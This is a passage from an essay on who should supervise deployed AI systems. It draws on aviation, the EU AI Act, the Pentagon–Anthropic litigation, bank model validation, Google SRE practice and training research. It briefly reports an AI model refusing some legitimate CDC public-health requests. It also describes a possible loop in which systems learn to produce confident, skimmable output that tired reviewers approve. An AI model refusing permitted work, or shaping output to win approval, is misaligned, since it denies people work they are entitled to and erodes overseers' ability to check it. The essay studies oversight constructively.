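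Boeing also had a technical argument, which resembles the case for functional knowledge. Its engineers reasoned that if MCAS failed, pilots would see the stabiliser moving when it shouldn't. Every 737 pilot learns to stop that fault by flipping two switches, whatever the cause. Boeing assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds, but one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator.

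The failure in service looked different from the one pilots had practised. MCAS moved the stabiliser for several seconds, stopped when the pilot countered it, and then started again, while other alarms gave false warnings about speed and an imminent stall. On 29 October 2018, the captain of a Lion Air flight countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the night before. They flipped the switches with the help of a third pilot who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, and landed safely, but they did not mention the switches in the aircraft's log.

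Boeing then told airlines about MCAS, and the FAA ordered them to add instructions for handling the fault to the manual. On 10 March 2019, the crew of an Ethiopian Airlines MAX did flip the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back by hand. All 157 people on board died.

These pilots lacked functional knowledge more than design knowledge. They needed to know that a bad sensor could make the aircraft dive repeatedly, and to have practised stopping it, but they did not need to read the code or understand why Boeing had relied on one sensor. The second crash also shows that a procedure issued after an accident is a poor substitute for practice, and that some faults leave even an informed operator very little time. When the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, it required Boeing to change the software so that MCAS compared two sensors and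 acted only once per event, and it required pilots to train for the failure in a simulator.

### What the EU AI Act requires

For high-risk AI systems, the EU's AI Act divides the work much as aviation does. The "provider", roughly the builder that puts the system on the market, must ensure that people can supervise it and must explain how. The deployer must find suitable people to do so.

Under Article 13, the provider must supply instructions for use. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, and the known or foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm. They must also explain how to interpret the system's output, what maintenance it needs, and what measures the provider has taken to help people oversee it.

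Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as appropriate, they must be able to understand its limits well enough to notice when it behaves oddly, interpret, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. For certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must normally confirm a match separately.

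The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that even correct use may create a serious risk, it must suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider first. These reports give the deployer a way to reach the engineers, though Article 26 sets no deadline for a reply.

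Article 26 does not define competence, training, authority or support. It sets no syllabus, exam or minimum hours of practice, and does not mention refresher courses. It also does not limit how many cases one person may oversee. Deployers may organise their staff as they see fit, as long as they carry out the oversight measures the provider indicates. One hospital could presumably meet the training requirement with a simulator course, and another might try to meet it with a 20-minute video. Until regulators or courts decide such cases, neither can be sure what is enough.

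Some of this vagueness is reasonable, because the same article covers both exam grading and border control. Researchers could not easily fill the gap, since Gaube and colleagues still list who is qualified to oversee AI as an open question.

Expertise in a task does not seem to be enough to supervise an AI system that performs it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. Although they knew the subject, they afterwards wanted a clearer description of their job and more insight into what the AI was good at and how it reached its decisions. They were asking for something like a type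 rating, which qualifies a pilot to fly a particular type of aircraft. The workshops only collected these wishes and did not test whether granting them would catch more errors.

The high-risk duties do not yet apply. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved their start to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products already under EU product law. Systems in service before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An employer that installs a recruitment tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could therefore run it for years without these duties, although public authorities may not have the same freedom.

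These rules may not apply to the invented insurer at all. The Act's list of high-risk insurance uses covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, but this company's agent handles home and car claims. Its managers would then have to decide for themselves how well to train their handlers.

### A customer that wanted the builder out

So far, the trouble has come from builders who told operators too little. A customer may also object to the builder having any say in how it uses the system. This was the US Department of War's position in its dispute with Anthropic. (The department is the former Department of Defense, which most people still call the Pentagon.)

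Since March 2025, the department had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude models for national security work. The terms of use prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. From late 2025, the department demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In March 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which shut it out of much defence work.

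The government argued that a military cannot depend on a system whose builder may object to how it is used. Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote in a memo that Anthropic could try to disable the model or change its behaviour during an operation. He later testified in writing that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. At a hearing in May, the Pentagon argued that the company might cut off its model at any time, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In a post quoted by MeriTalk, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

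Anthropic replied that once a Claude model is running on the department's systems, the company cannot see the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut. The model does not change on its own, and an update means replacing it with a newly trained one. The department and outside cloud companies test each new model before approving it for operational use, and Anthropic does not supervise those tests. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and the company had no technical way to enforce them.

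Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also defended the restrictions by telling Michael that the company's proposals came from understanding how these particular models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing the military's expertise. But the company also said that dropping the limits would contradict its values. A customer could accept a builder's warning that a system is unreliable and still reject limits based on the builder's values.

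The courts have disagreed. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside one of the designations. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the record did not explain why testing each model before use would miss hidden biases. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a law with a broader definition of supply chain risk. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority opinion, in which Judge Gregory Katsas took seriously the prospect that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and make military operations fail.

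The majority also answered Anthropic's point about access. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the judges reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department cannot keep using old versions forever. They did not require a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered deliberate subversion by deceptive means. In a passage quoted by CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), she warned that under the majority's reading a contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the department considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in court.

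On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take it. The designation that the ruling upheld remains in force until the full court acts.

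Whichever side wins, a builder that cannot see what its model is asked to do, or how it responds, cannot notice when the model goes wrong. The department's own staff have to do that, and the builder affects these systems mainly when it supplies a new version. The staff may still need the builder to repair faults, and a customer that shuts out the builder avoids its interference but also loses its help. In 2025, for example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic found out and worked with the agency and outside partners to make the model usable for public health work.

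### Licences for a machine that keeps changing

At the appeals hearing, two of the judges made remarks that also apply to licensing operators. Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", and Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A licence is evidence that its holder knows how a particular machine behaves. That evidence is useful to an employer if the machine behaves the same way next month and somebody understands it well enough to write the exam.

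Aircraft and reactors mostly meet both conditions. Their owners change them slowly, under formal controls, and engineers can usually explain why a part failed. A claims agent may change whenever the software firm edits its instructions or the lab replaces the model. Even when nothing has changed, two customers who describe the same leak in different words may get different decisions. Boeing knew about MCAS and could have put it in the manual, but a lab may not know about a fault in its model until a customer runs into it. Article 13 only requires a provider to describe known or foreseeable risks.

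The usual reply is that operators can requalify after each update. Pilots already do this, with training that depends on the size of the change. The FAA grades the differences between related aircraft from A to E. At level A, pilots can just read about the change, while level E requires a full course for a new type. The insurer could similarly test its claims handlers before a new version goes live. Its quality team could run the new version on 200 closed claims, pick 20 that it got wrong, and see how many of those errors each handler catches. If 40 handlers each spent half a day on this four times a year, it would take 80 working days, a little over a third of one full-time job. That seems manageable for a company that pays thousands of claims.

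Version control would help too. The models on the Pentagon's systems stay the same until someone replaces them, so operators there can learn how one version behaves. But a fixed model can still be unpredictable when given a kind of claim that nobody has tried on it. Handlers can cope with some of this by learning where the agent tends to be unreliable, much as a pilot learns to distrust an instrument in icing conditions without knowing its circuit diagram. But they can't practise for a failure that nobody has imagined, and the Three Mile Island simulator had the same weakness.

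Someone also has to decide how big a change is. Boeing proposed that the MAX needed only level B training, and it had a financial stake in the answer. A software firm that wants customers to accept an update quickly has a similar reason to call it minor. The insurer's own test on old claims gives some protection, because it measures what the agent does, regardless of how the release notes describe the update.

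An update can also make an experienced handler's knowledge misleading. The handler who learned that the agent merges two leaks into one may keep checking those files after the new version has stopped doing it, while it makes a new mistake with windscreens. She needs to know that the version has changed and have some time to learn how the new one behaves before it pays claims unsupervised. The insurer could ask for 30 days' notice of any change and the right to keep the old version running during that time. The software firm can promise this only if the lab keeps the old model available for that long.

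## The case for dividing supervision among several parties

Keeping the old version for 30 days requires three companies to cooperate, and so does tracing many faults. Suppose the lab releases a new model and the insurer's agent begins to misread dates. A customer whose policy started on 20 March reports that a leak occurred on 04/03, meaning 4 March. The agent reads the date as 3 April and pays the claim. A handler who reads the customer's letter can see that the ceiling was wet before the policy began. The software firm may see the same mistake at 40 other insurers, and the lab can find out what changed in the model, but only the insurer can stop its own payments immediately. All three companies also have a stake in whether the software firm is judged to have been responsible for catching the fault before passing on the new model.

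The case for dividing supervision is that no single party has the knowledge, visibility, authority and independence to supervise the system alone. Engineers who stayed on after the handoff would lack the authority, and claims handlers would not see what happens at other insurers, even with better training. An outside auditor has no stake in the result but may not arrive until months later. Having each party do the part it can already do is probably cheaper than giving one party everything it lacks.

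One of the regulators Culley interviewed described the same problem in trading. In theory, a regulator could decide better than any firm when to stop an algorithm, because it can see trading across exchanges and types of asset. But the interviewee did not believe that the authorities would notice a fault quickly enough to react, whereas a trading firm can act within seconds, even though it sees less.

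### What Passi and Singh ask of builders and deployers

Passi and Singh want builders and deployers to share responsibility for oversight, and their laboratory fieldwork helps explain why. In one task, an agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "swing" (leg in the air) or "stance" (leg on the ground). The labels are meaningful only while the fly is walking, so the agent had to line up the leg's speed with a second file marking when the fly was walking.

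The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB starts at one. An agent that moves data between them without correcting for this attaches every label to the wrong frame of the video. The code still runs without errors, and the graph looks plausible. The lead researcher could quickly check for larger mistakes by looking at a graph of a walking fly's leg movements. The left and right legs alternate, so their lines should rise and fall in turn. He needed to know about flies to think of that check, and about the two languages to suspect the one-frame shift. A builder could easily add such a graph to its product, but would probably need a biologist to choose the graph.

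The team also argued about how much of the method to put in the agent's instructions. A long prompt that spelled out the intermediate steps could do much of the agent's work for it, while a short one left the agent to guess. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt but cost more to run with the long one. An insurer would face a similar choice, since claims handlers who have to write out every step might gain little by giving the claim to an agent.

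Passi and Singh therefore ask builders to make agents easier to inspect and direct. A user should be able to click on part of an answer and see the steps behind it. At the insurer, clicking on a payment of €1,400 might show the repair estimate and price list the agent used. Builders should also explain how each setting affects the agent's behaviour, and fit the amount of detail to the user. An expert on a high-stakes task may need the full record of actions, while a novice may do better with alerts and a short summary. An explanation the agent gives afterwards is a poor substitute, because it can be incomplete or wrong.

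Passi and Singh ask deployers to settle several things before adopting an agent. The contract should give the deployer access to the logs it would need after an incident, and the right to an independent assessment. Otherwise, an insurer that discovers a month of bad payments depends on the software firm's goodwill to investigate them. The deployer should also define what counts as an incident, including cases where the agent reached an acceptable answer by an unacceptable method. It should name the people who can halt the agent, withdraw its passwords or order it to repeat a task, and give them time for this work. They also want oversight at several levels, so that individual users have controls, teams have a way to escalate problems, and the organisation audits the whole.

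### The user's second job

Users now do most of this supervision alone, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026). (Passi co-wrote both works, so their agreement is not independent support.) Companies and policymakers tell users to review outputs, prevent harm and double-check for mistakes, but users mostly lack the tools to do so. They also have to supervise the agent while using it to get work done. To judge each request for approval, they need expertise and a memory of the steps before it. Many users respond by approving requests without reading them closely.

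Poor supervision could eventually harm the developer as well as the customer. Developers often use people's approval to evaluate and train their systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, a developer may count those approvals as successes, and later versions may produce summaries that are more confident and easier to skim. Mitchell and colleagues describe this feedback loop as a possibility and have not measured it in a deployed agent.

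They collect more than 20 measures, some for developers and some for deployers. A few of them might look like this at the insurer:

| Measure | Who introduces it | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Recording a view first | Developer | The handler enters an estimate before seeing the agent's |
| Reviewing in batches | Developer | The handler sees all the agent's changes to a claim together |
| Automatic pre-checks | Developer | Software compares dates and sums before a person looks at the claim |
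| Planted errors | Developer and deployer | The quality team slips known mistakes into the queue and counts how many the handlers miss |
| Rotation and breaks | Deployer | Handlers alternate between checking the agent and settling claims themselves |
| Separate roles | Deployer | Nobody approves payments whose approval benefits them |

Several of these measures, such as breaks, rotation and planted errors, help even when a supervisor hasn't noticed their attention slipping. The measures also have drawbacks. Recording how long each handler spends on a claim is workplace surveillance, and a manager could later use the figures in a pay review. Early evidence also suggests that users may dislike systems that make them think harder before accepting an answer.

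Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions. This shows that the new task is harder, but not that people won't learn it. The second is that better logs and explanations would help. They partly accept this, but point out that no interface can cure the fatigue of a long shift. The third is that better-aligned AI will make supervision unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on users' preferences relies on the same tired people. Their position paper draws largely on research into older kinds of automation. They make a good case that users have too much to do, but do not test whether the proposed measures would help users catch more of an agent's mistakes.

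### How banks validate their models

Banks have divided supervision in this way for years. In bank regulation, a model is a complex statistical, economic or financial method that turns data into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will not repay a loan. In 2011, US regulators issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on how banks should check such models. On 17 April 2026, three agencies replaced it with the text in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

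The developers first state what the model is for, then choose the data and method and test the result. The managers who will use the model can question the developers' assumptions. Validators then review the model, generally before its first use. They check whether the design makes sense, including the choice of data and the evidence from the developers' tests. They also compare the model's estimates with actual outcomes, such as how many borrowers failed to repay.

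Once the model is in use, the bank monitors whether its customers, products or markets have changed so much that the model's estimates no longer hold. If they have, the bank may adjust or rebuild the model. Where the bank's internal auditors are involved, they judge whether the whole process is rigorous and generally do not repeat the validation. In an emergency, a bank may use a model before validation is complete, but it should consider limiting that use or watching the results more closely.

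The guidance calls the critical part of this work "effective challenge". The people who do it need enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. If they lack standing, the head of lending can ignore even a brilliant validator and keep using a bad model.

The 2011 text said that people who neither developed nor used a model should generally validate it. The new, looser text still asks for sufficient independence and warns about conflicts of interest, but says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organises its risk staff. This could let a bank use a knowledgeable reviewer from a neighbouring team, but it could also make it easier to choose a friendly one.

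Banks that buy a model may never see its code or the data behind it. In their guidance, the Federal Reserve and other agencies still expect these banks to understand the model's design and performance and to compare its results with real outcomes. The banks can hire an outside party to validate the model. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

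They also left generative and agentic AI out of it, on the grounds that these are new and changing quickly. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks and is one of the three agencies, wrote in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) that they planned to ask for information about banks' use of such systems. In November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a separate framework to help its examiners assess them. (The OCC now calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order.)

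In that framework, the OCC (2026) suggests judging risk by possible consequences rather than technical sophistication. A simple agent that can start a payment may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) writes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* that banks may base how often they validate a system, and how independent the validators are, on how quickly the system changes and how much it relies on outside suppliers. The framework sets no requirements for banks. A bank that bought a claims agent like the insurer's could copy the older division of labour, but would have to work out for itself how to validate an agent that its supplier might change every week.

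### How Google's engineers accept a service and hand it back

Developers at Google can hand a service to site reliability engineers, who specialise in keeping software running. The two groups do much of their bargaining at this handoff, when the engineers decide whether to accept the service. Google's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model* describes the usual first step, a production readiness review, which identifies what the service needs to run reliably.

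O'Reilly's edition of the same chapter explains that the engineers evaluate the service, decide whether it merits their support, and negotiate any fixes needed first. Enterprise Training's course outline, *SRE Engagement*, lists the stages as engagement, analysis, reworking the software, training, onboarding and continuous improvement. An engineer writing for USENIX, a computing association, used such reviews to share scarce expertise with many development teams. The reviews typically cover whether staff can see what the service is doing, how they would handle an incident, whether the service can cope with growth, and how it would recover from a disaster. The engineer found that documentation alone was no substitute for helping a team with its particular problems.

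The reliability engineers then carry the pager, meaning they receive the service's urgent alerts. If developers later make the service too unreliable or too noisy, the two groups first try to agree on improvements. In extreme cases, the engineers can "give back the pager". According to *25% on-call rule, paging, actionable alerts* (2019), a set of notes on Google's book about the practice, the developers then answer all the alerts until the service meets the engineers' standards again.

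In an interview published by Google, the head of the group said he often warned developers that if they built a system that was a disaster to run, his engineers would leave for other teams and he would let them. Once too few remained, the developers would have to go back to running it themselves. The threat was credible because engineers could move freely between teams.

Responsibility can also move in both directions during an ordinary upgrade. In an example from Google Cloud, developers write a new version of a service and support it themselves while they fix its early problems. Once most users have moved over, the reliability engineers take over on-call support for the new version and hand support for the old one back to the developers, who eventually shut it down.

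Like Vogels's account of Amazon, this is largely a company describing its own practice, and it gives no figures on how many failures the practice prevents. The original edition of Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* is also a decade old, and the book's web page advertises a completely rewritten edition about how the practice has changed. Google's *SRE Engagement Model* acknowledges that the approach works less well when a team's area is too large and complex.

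The insurer could give its handlers the same rights to refuse the system and to hand it back. Its contract might say that if more than 3% of a weekly sample of payments are wrong, the software firm's engineers must review every payment at the firm's expense until the rate has stayed below 1% for a month. That would give the firm a reason to test updates carefully. But the insurer and the software firm are separate companies, while Google's two groups work for one company that can order either of them to go on call. The software firm might have no engineers to spare, or might dispute what counts as a wrong payment. The handlers would also need a real chance to refuse before launch, which is difficult if their managers have already announced the savings.

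### Regulating the vendor directly

Culley accepts that many trading firms will continue to rely on software vendors, and proposes that the UK regulate those vendors as well. British law already requires "recognised" exchanges, clearing houses and securities depositories to meet strict standards for governance, finances and controls. He would add a new type of recognised body, the Recognised Software Vendor.

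A recognised vendor would stress-test its algorithms on historic market data pooled from all its clients. It would organise market-wide drills in which clients used their kill functions together, and hold them more often for algorithms based on machine learning. It would keep one register of its algorithms, replacing the separate ones its clients now keep, and pay for regular outside reviews. Its senior managers would come under the UK rules that make key people in finance personally accountable. The trading firms would still monitor their own trading and help with the tests.

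This arrangement uses what each party has. A vendor with 100 clients can test against far more situations than any one client can, and the regulator could examine a few good registers instead of many poor ones. A similar arrangement might suit the software firm, which could test each new version of the claims agent on old claims from all its customers if privacy law and the contracts allowed it.

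Culley admits that vendors would have to hire compliance staff and would probably pass on the cost, and that the scheme would not suit firms that trade with their own secret algorithms. He is perhaps too optimistic in expecting recognised vendors to be free of the pressures that push trading firms to take excessive risks. A vendor still makes money by selling software and may not want to tell 100 clients about a fault. Firms could also treat recognition as a reason to stop learning how the software works, and Culley himself says they should worry about relying too much on vendors.

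### Faults that fall between the parties

Dividing the work creates new places where faults can go unnoticed. Python and MATLAB each count correctly by their own rules, and the one-frame error appears only when data passes between them. The bank guidance addresses a similar danger by advising banks to consider how their models interact, as well as the risk of each model alone.

People may also relax because somebody else is watching. When the new model misreads dates, the handlers may assume that the software firm tested it, while the firm assumes that the handlers will report anything strange. Incorrect payments then go out for six weeks, even though both have done their assigned jobs.

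A division of duties would therefore have to name one party to act first on each kind of fault, and set a deadline. For the date problem, the lab might announce a new model 30 days ahead, the software firm might have ten days to test it on each insurer's old claims, and a named manager at the insurer would decide whether to use it. One party also has to be responsible for the overall result, including faults that nobody listed. The insurer is the natural choice, since it makes the payments, but it needs the right to call the other companies into a joint investigation before anyone has established who is at fault.

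The parties should also have a default that applies until they agree. At Google, when a team gives back the pager, only the developers are on call, so everyone knows who will answer. The insurer's default could let any of the three companies pause payments above a certain sum, but allow only the insurer to lift the pause. Some pauses will be unnecessary, so the insurer needs enough staff to handle the affected claims by hand.

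### Blame for the person with least control

Dividing duties can also shift blame downwards. Passi and Singh borrow the term "moral crumple zone" from a 2019 article by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her cases was Three Mile Island, where much of the blame fell on operators whose control panel had misled them.

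The claims handler could easily end up in this position. Suppose she has to approve 200 of the agent's recommendations in a seven-hour day, or about one every two minutes. The software firm chose what appears on her screen, her manager set the target, and the lab changed the model. But her name is on the approvals, so after a bad month she is the easiest person to identify.

This is a serious objection to dividing duties in a written document, because the builder and the deployer usually write it. To meet the objection, they would have to give whoever holds each duty the time, information and authority to carry it out, and drop the duty if they can't. The insurer could limit the number of claims per handler and promise not to penalize anyone for pausing the agent in good faith. The system should also record what the handler could see when she approved a payment, so that an investigator can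 find out if the screen showed only a total and a green tick.

The contract also has to divide the cost of failure. If the software firm has to pay part of any loss caused by its updates, it has a reason to show the handler more than a green tick. But firms will argue about causes, and a small insurer may not have the bargaining power to get such a clause. This is a practical argument for something like Culley's scheme, in which the regulator sets the vendor's duties so that customers don't have to negotiate them in each contract.

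### Independent reviewers who know too little

People with no stake in a system often do not understand it. Compliance staff at trading firms, for example, had to rely on what programmers told them. When reviewers lack that understanding, independent review can become a check of the paperwork. One of Culley's interviewees said his firm had hired consultants a month before the European trading rules took effect and asked them to do only the minimum. A consultant who helps firms with these rules told Culley that the US securities regulator paid more attention than the FCA to harmful interactions between algorithms, which suggests that UK reviewers look more at process.

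The bank guidance offers a partial solution. It says that when a model's theory is hard to evaluate, comparing the model with another may be more practical. A reviewer at the insurer could have two senior handlers settle 300 closed claims without seeing the agent's answers, then compare their answers with the agent's. She could also plant claims with ambiguous dates or old leaks. This requires knowledge of claims and some statistics, but she wouldn't need to read code.

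The terms of the review would have to say what the reviewer must be able to do, and give her access to the live agent, the logs and the builders' own test results. She should choose the test claims herself, because a software firm could pick ones the agent handles well. Somebody other than the manager responsible for the agent's savings should decide her pay. She also needs the power to delay a launch, or at least to take her objection to the board.

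The insurer could also test her by asking the software firm for a version with several deliberate faults and seeing how many she finds. If she misses most of them, she needs more training or a colleague who has built such systems. If she finds the wrong payments but can't say why the agent made them, the insurer can still refuse to launch the agent, but will need the builders to repair it.

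## Does a supervisor need to know how the system was built?

A reviewer who finds wrong payments but can't explain them has done only part of a supervisor's job. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into monitoring a system and intervening in it, with intervention ranging from correcting one output to retraining the model. Because these jobs require such different knowledge, it helps to split them into five steps: noticing a fault, judging whether it matters, stopping the system, finding the cause and repairing it.

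Suppose the insurer's agent starts paying hotel bills for customers whose kitchens have flooded. Only some of the company's home policies cover a hotel, but the agent pays under all of them. A handler notices because she remembers that one of these customers bought the cheapest policy. Her manager works out that 40 such claims a week, at €300 each, would cost €12,000. He stops the payments by sending every hotel claim to a human handler. An engineer at the software firm then finds that, since the last update, the tool that looks up policies has returned the text of the most expensive policy whenever the customer's own file is slow to load. She changes the tool to return an error message instead.

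The handler and her manager had never heard of the lookup tool. They knew what the agent normally did with hotel claims, which is functional knowledge, and they knew insurance. On this account, trained operators can take the first three steps and call the builders for the other two.

Someone who wants the builders to supervise could reply that the steps are harder to separate than that. Until the engineer found the cause, the manager could not know that the same fault affected claims for garden sheds and stolen bicycles, so he underestimated the damage and stopped too little. Seyfert's traders had a similar problem with strategies designed to lose small sums in normal times.

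### Learning to fire a phaser

In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (1983), the psychologists Kieras and Bovair tested whether people operate a machine better if they know how it works. They built a control panel with a power switch, a selector knob, two buttons and four lights. Their 40 participants had to make one of the lights flash.

Half of the participants first learned that the panel fired the phasers, or ray guns, of the starship in *Star Trek*. Power flowed from the ship to a booster and then into two storage units, and the knob selected which unit supplied the phasers. These participants studied a diagram and took a quiz until they got every answer right, which took 19 minutes on average. The other half learned nothing about the inside of the panel.

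Everyone then received the same training in ten procedures, two for normal use and eight for when a part had failed. The people who knew how the panel worked learned each procedure in 194 seconds on average, compared with 270 for the others. Over three tests, they used a correct procedure 80% of the time, against 67%. They were also better at leaving out unnecessary steps. If the booster's light stayed off, for example, nothing after it could work, so there was no point in pressing a button. A week later, the people who knew how the panel worked took such shortcuts in 48% of the cases that allowed one, compared with 16% for the others.

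Learning how the panel worked took people 19 minutes and saved them about 13 minutes over the ten procedures. It also led some of them to conclude wrongly that the panel could not fire, so they did not press the button at all. This mistake made up 28% of their errors, compared with 5% of the others' errors. An engineer who is sure she knows the cause of a fault may likewise skip the simple test that would prove her wrong.

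In a second experiment, ten people had to work out the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. When they first met the faults, the five who knew how the panel worked tried about nine actions per fault, compared with 23 for the five who didn't. Some in the uninformed group suspected the experimenters of cheating ("You might be tricking me"). By the third round, practice had brought that group down to about eight actions per fault, as few as the informed group.

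Trial and error is harmless on a laboratory panel, but on a live claims system the 14 extra actions might include paying some claims twice. So the result supports knowing how a system works when the fault is new and experiments could do harm, but it matters less for faults that operators have met many times. Kieras and Bovair made a similar point about the telephone, which almost everyone can use without knowing how the network connects a call.

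### Why courses in theory often fail

Other research from the same period seems to contradict these results. In *On Looking into the Black Box*, Rouse and Morris (1985) reviewed studies of whether operators and repair technicians benefit from learning the principles behind their equipment, such as thermodynamics or electricity. They cite five studies of industrial process control in which such teaching did not improve performance and sometimes made it worse. Their review of troubleshooting experiments, published in *Human Factors* the same year, contains considerable evidence for similar conclusions.

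In one study of electronics repair, trainees knew the most theory immediately after their course, when they were worst at finding faults. Three years later, they had forgotten some of the theory and become better at the work. A review of seven studies found that technicians' scores on tests of theory and job knowledge did not correlate with how well they did the job. In studies of mathematics teaching, students who learned the general principles were better at answering questions about mathematics, while students who learned methods of calculation were better at solving problems.

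The two lines of research taught people different things. In process control, a course in theory might explain how heat moves through a liquid. Kieras and Bovair taught people which switch fed which part and what each light meant, so participants could use the diagram to work out what to do next. The theory of heat transfer applies to the whole plant, but an operator who understands it may still not know which valve to close.

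Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, tested this explanation with 30 people and the same kind of panel. He varied whether people read about *Star Trek* and whether they learned how the controls connected to the parts inside.

| What people learned | Average number of actions tried per situation |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the inside | 24.3 |
| The invented physics of phasers, but not the controls | 17.7 |
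| How the controls and parts connect, without the story | 6.3 |
| How the controls and parts connect, with the story | 6.3 |

People who read the invented physics studied antimatter and "energon rings" and passed a quiz on them. They did a little better than people who had learned nothing, but the difference was not statistically significant. The people who learned only the connections did as well as anyone, even though they weren't told what the parts did or why the panel had them.

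Rouse and Morris reached a compatible conclusion, that the value of theory depends heavily on how a course presents it and on whether trainees learn when to use it. They also found that step-by-step procedures were at least as useful as principles, which makes sense if the procedure covers the fault. When it doesn't, the operator has to work out the next step, and an explanation of how the system's parts connect can help.

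The insurer could easily apply this by giving handlers a one-page diagram of which documents the agent reads, in what order, and what it does when one is missing. This would probably help more than a lecture on how language models predict the next word, which would be the equivalent of the antimatter lesson. A handler with the diagram might have suspected the lookup tool on the first day and opened the policy text the agent had used.

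Such a diagram shows how the builders put the system together, which is a small piece of design knowledge. It leaves out most of what they know, including why they chose this arrangement and what they tried before. Kieras's participants did not need those reasons, but they only had to operate the panel. Someone who wanted to remove one of its storage units would need to know that the second was there because continuous use could burn out the first.

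Practice also teaches people what to look for. Rouse and Morris describe an experiment by Kessel and Wickens in which some people learned to detect failures while controlling a system by hand, and others while watching an automatic controller. When both groups later monitored the automatic version, those who had trained by hand were better at detecting failures. A study of aircraft controls by Ephrath and Young seems at first to suggest almost the opposite, so the benefit may depend on the task. If the benefit holds for claims, a handler who has settled hotel claims herself should notice a strange one sooner than someone who has only reviewed the agent's decisions.

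These results are less certain for a claims agent than for a phaser panel. The panel had a few parts, each of which either worked or didn't, while the agent's decision can depend on how a customer words a letter.

### Catching an AI system's mistakes

Recent experiments with AI have tested subject expertise, explanations and training separately. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that people could learn to detect AI failures without being experts in the task. The medical evidence indicates that non-experts would at least be at a disadvantage.

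The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

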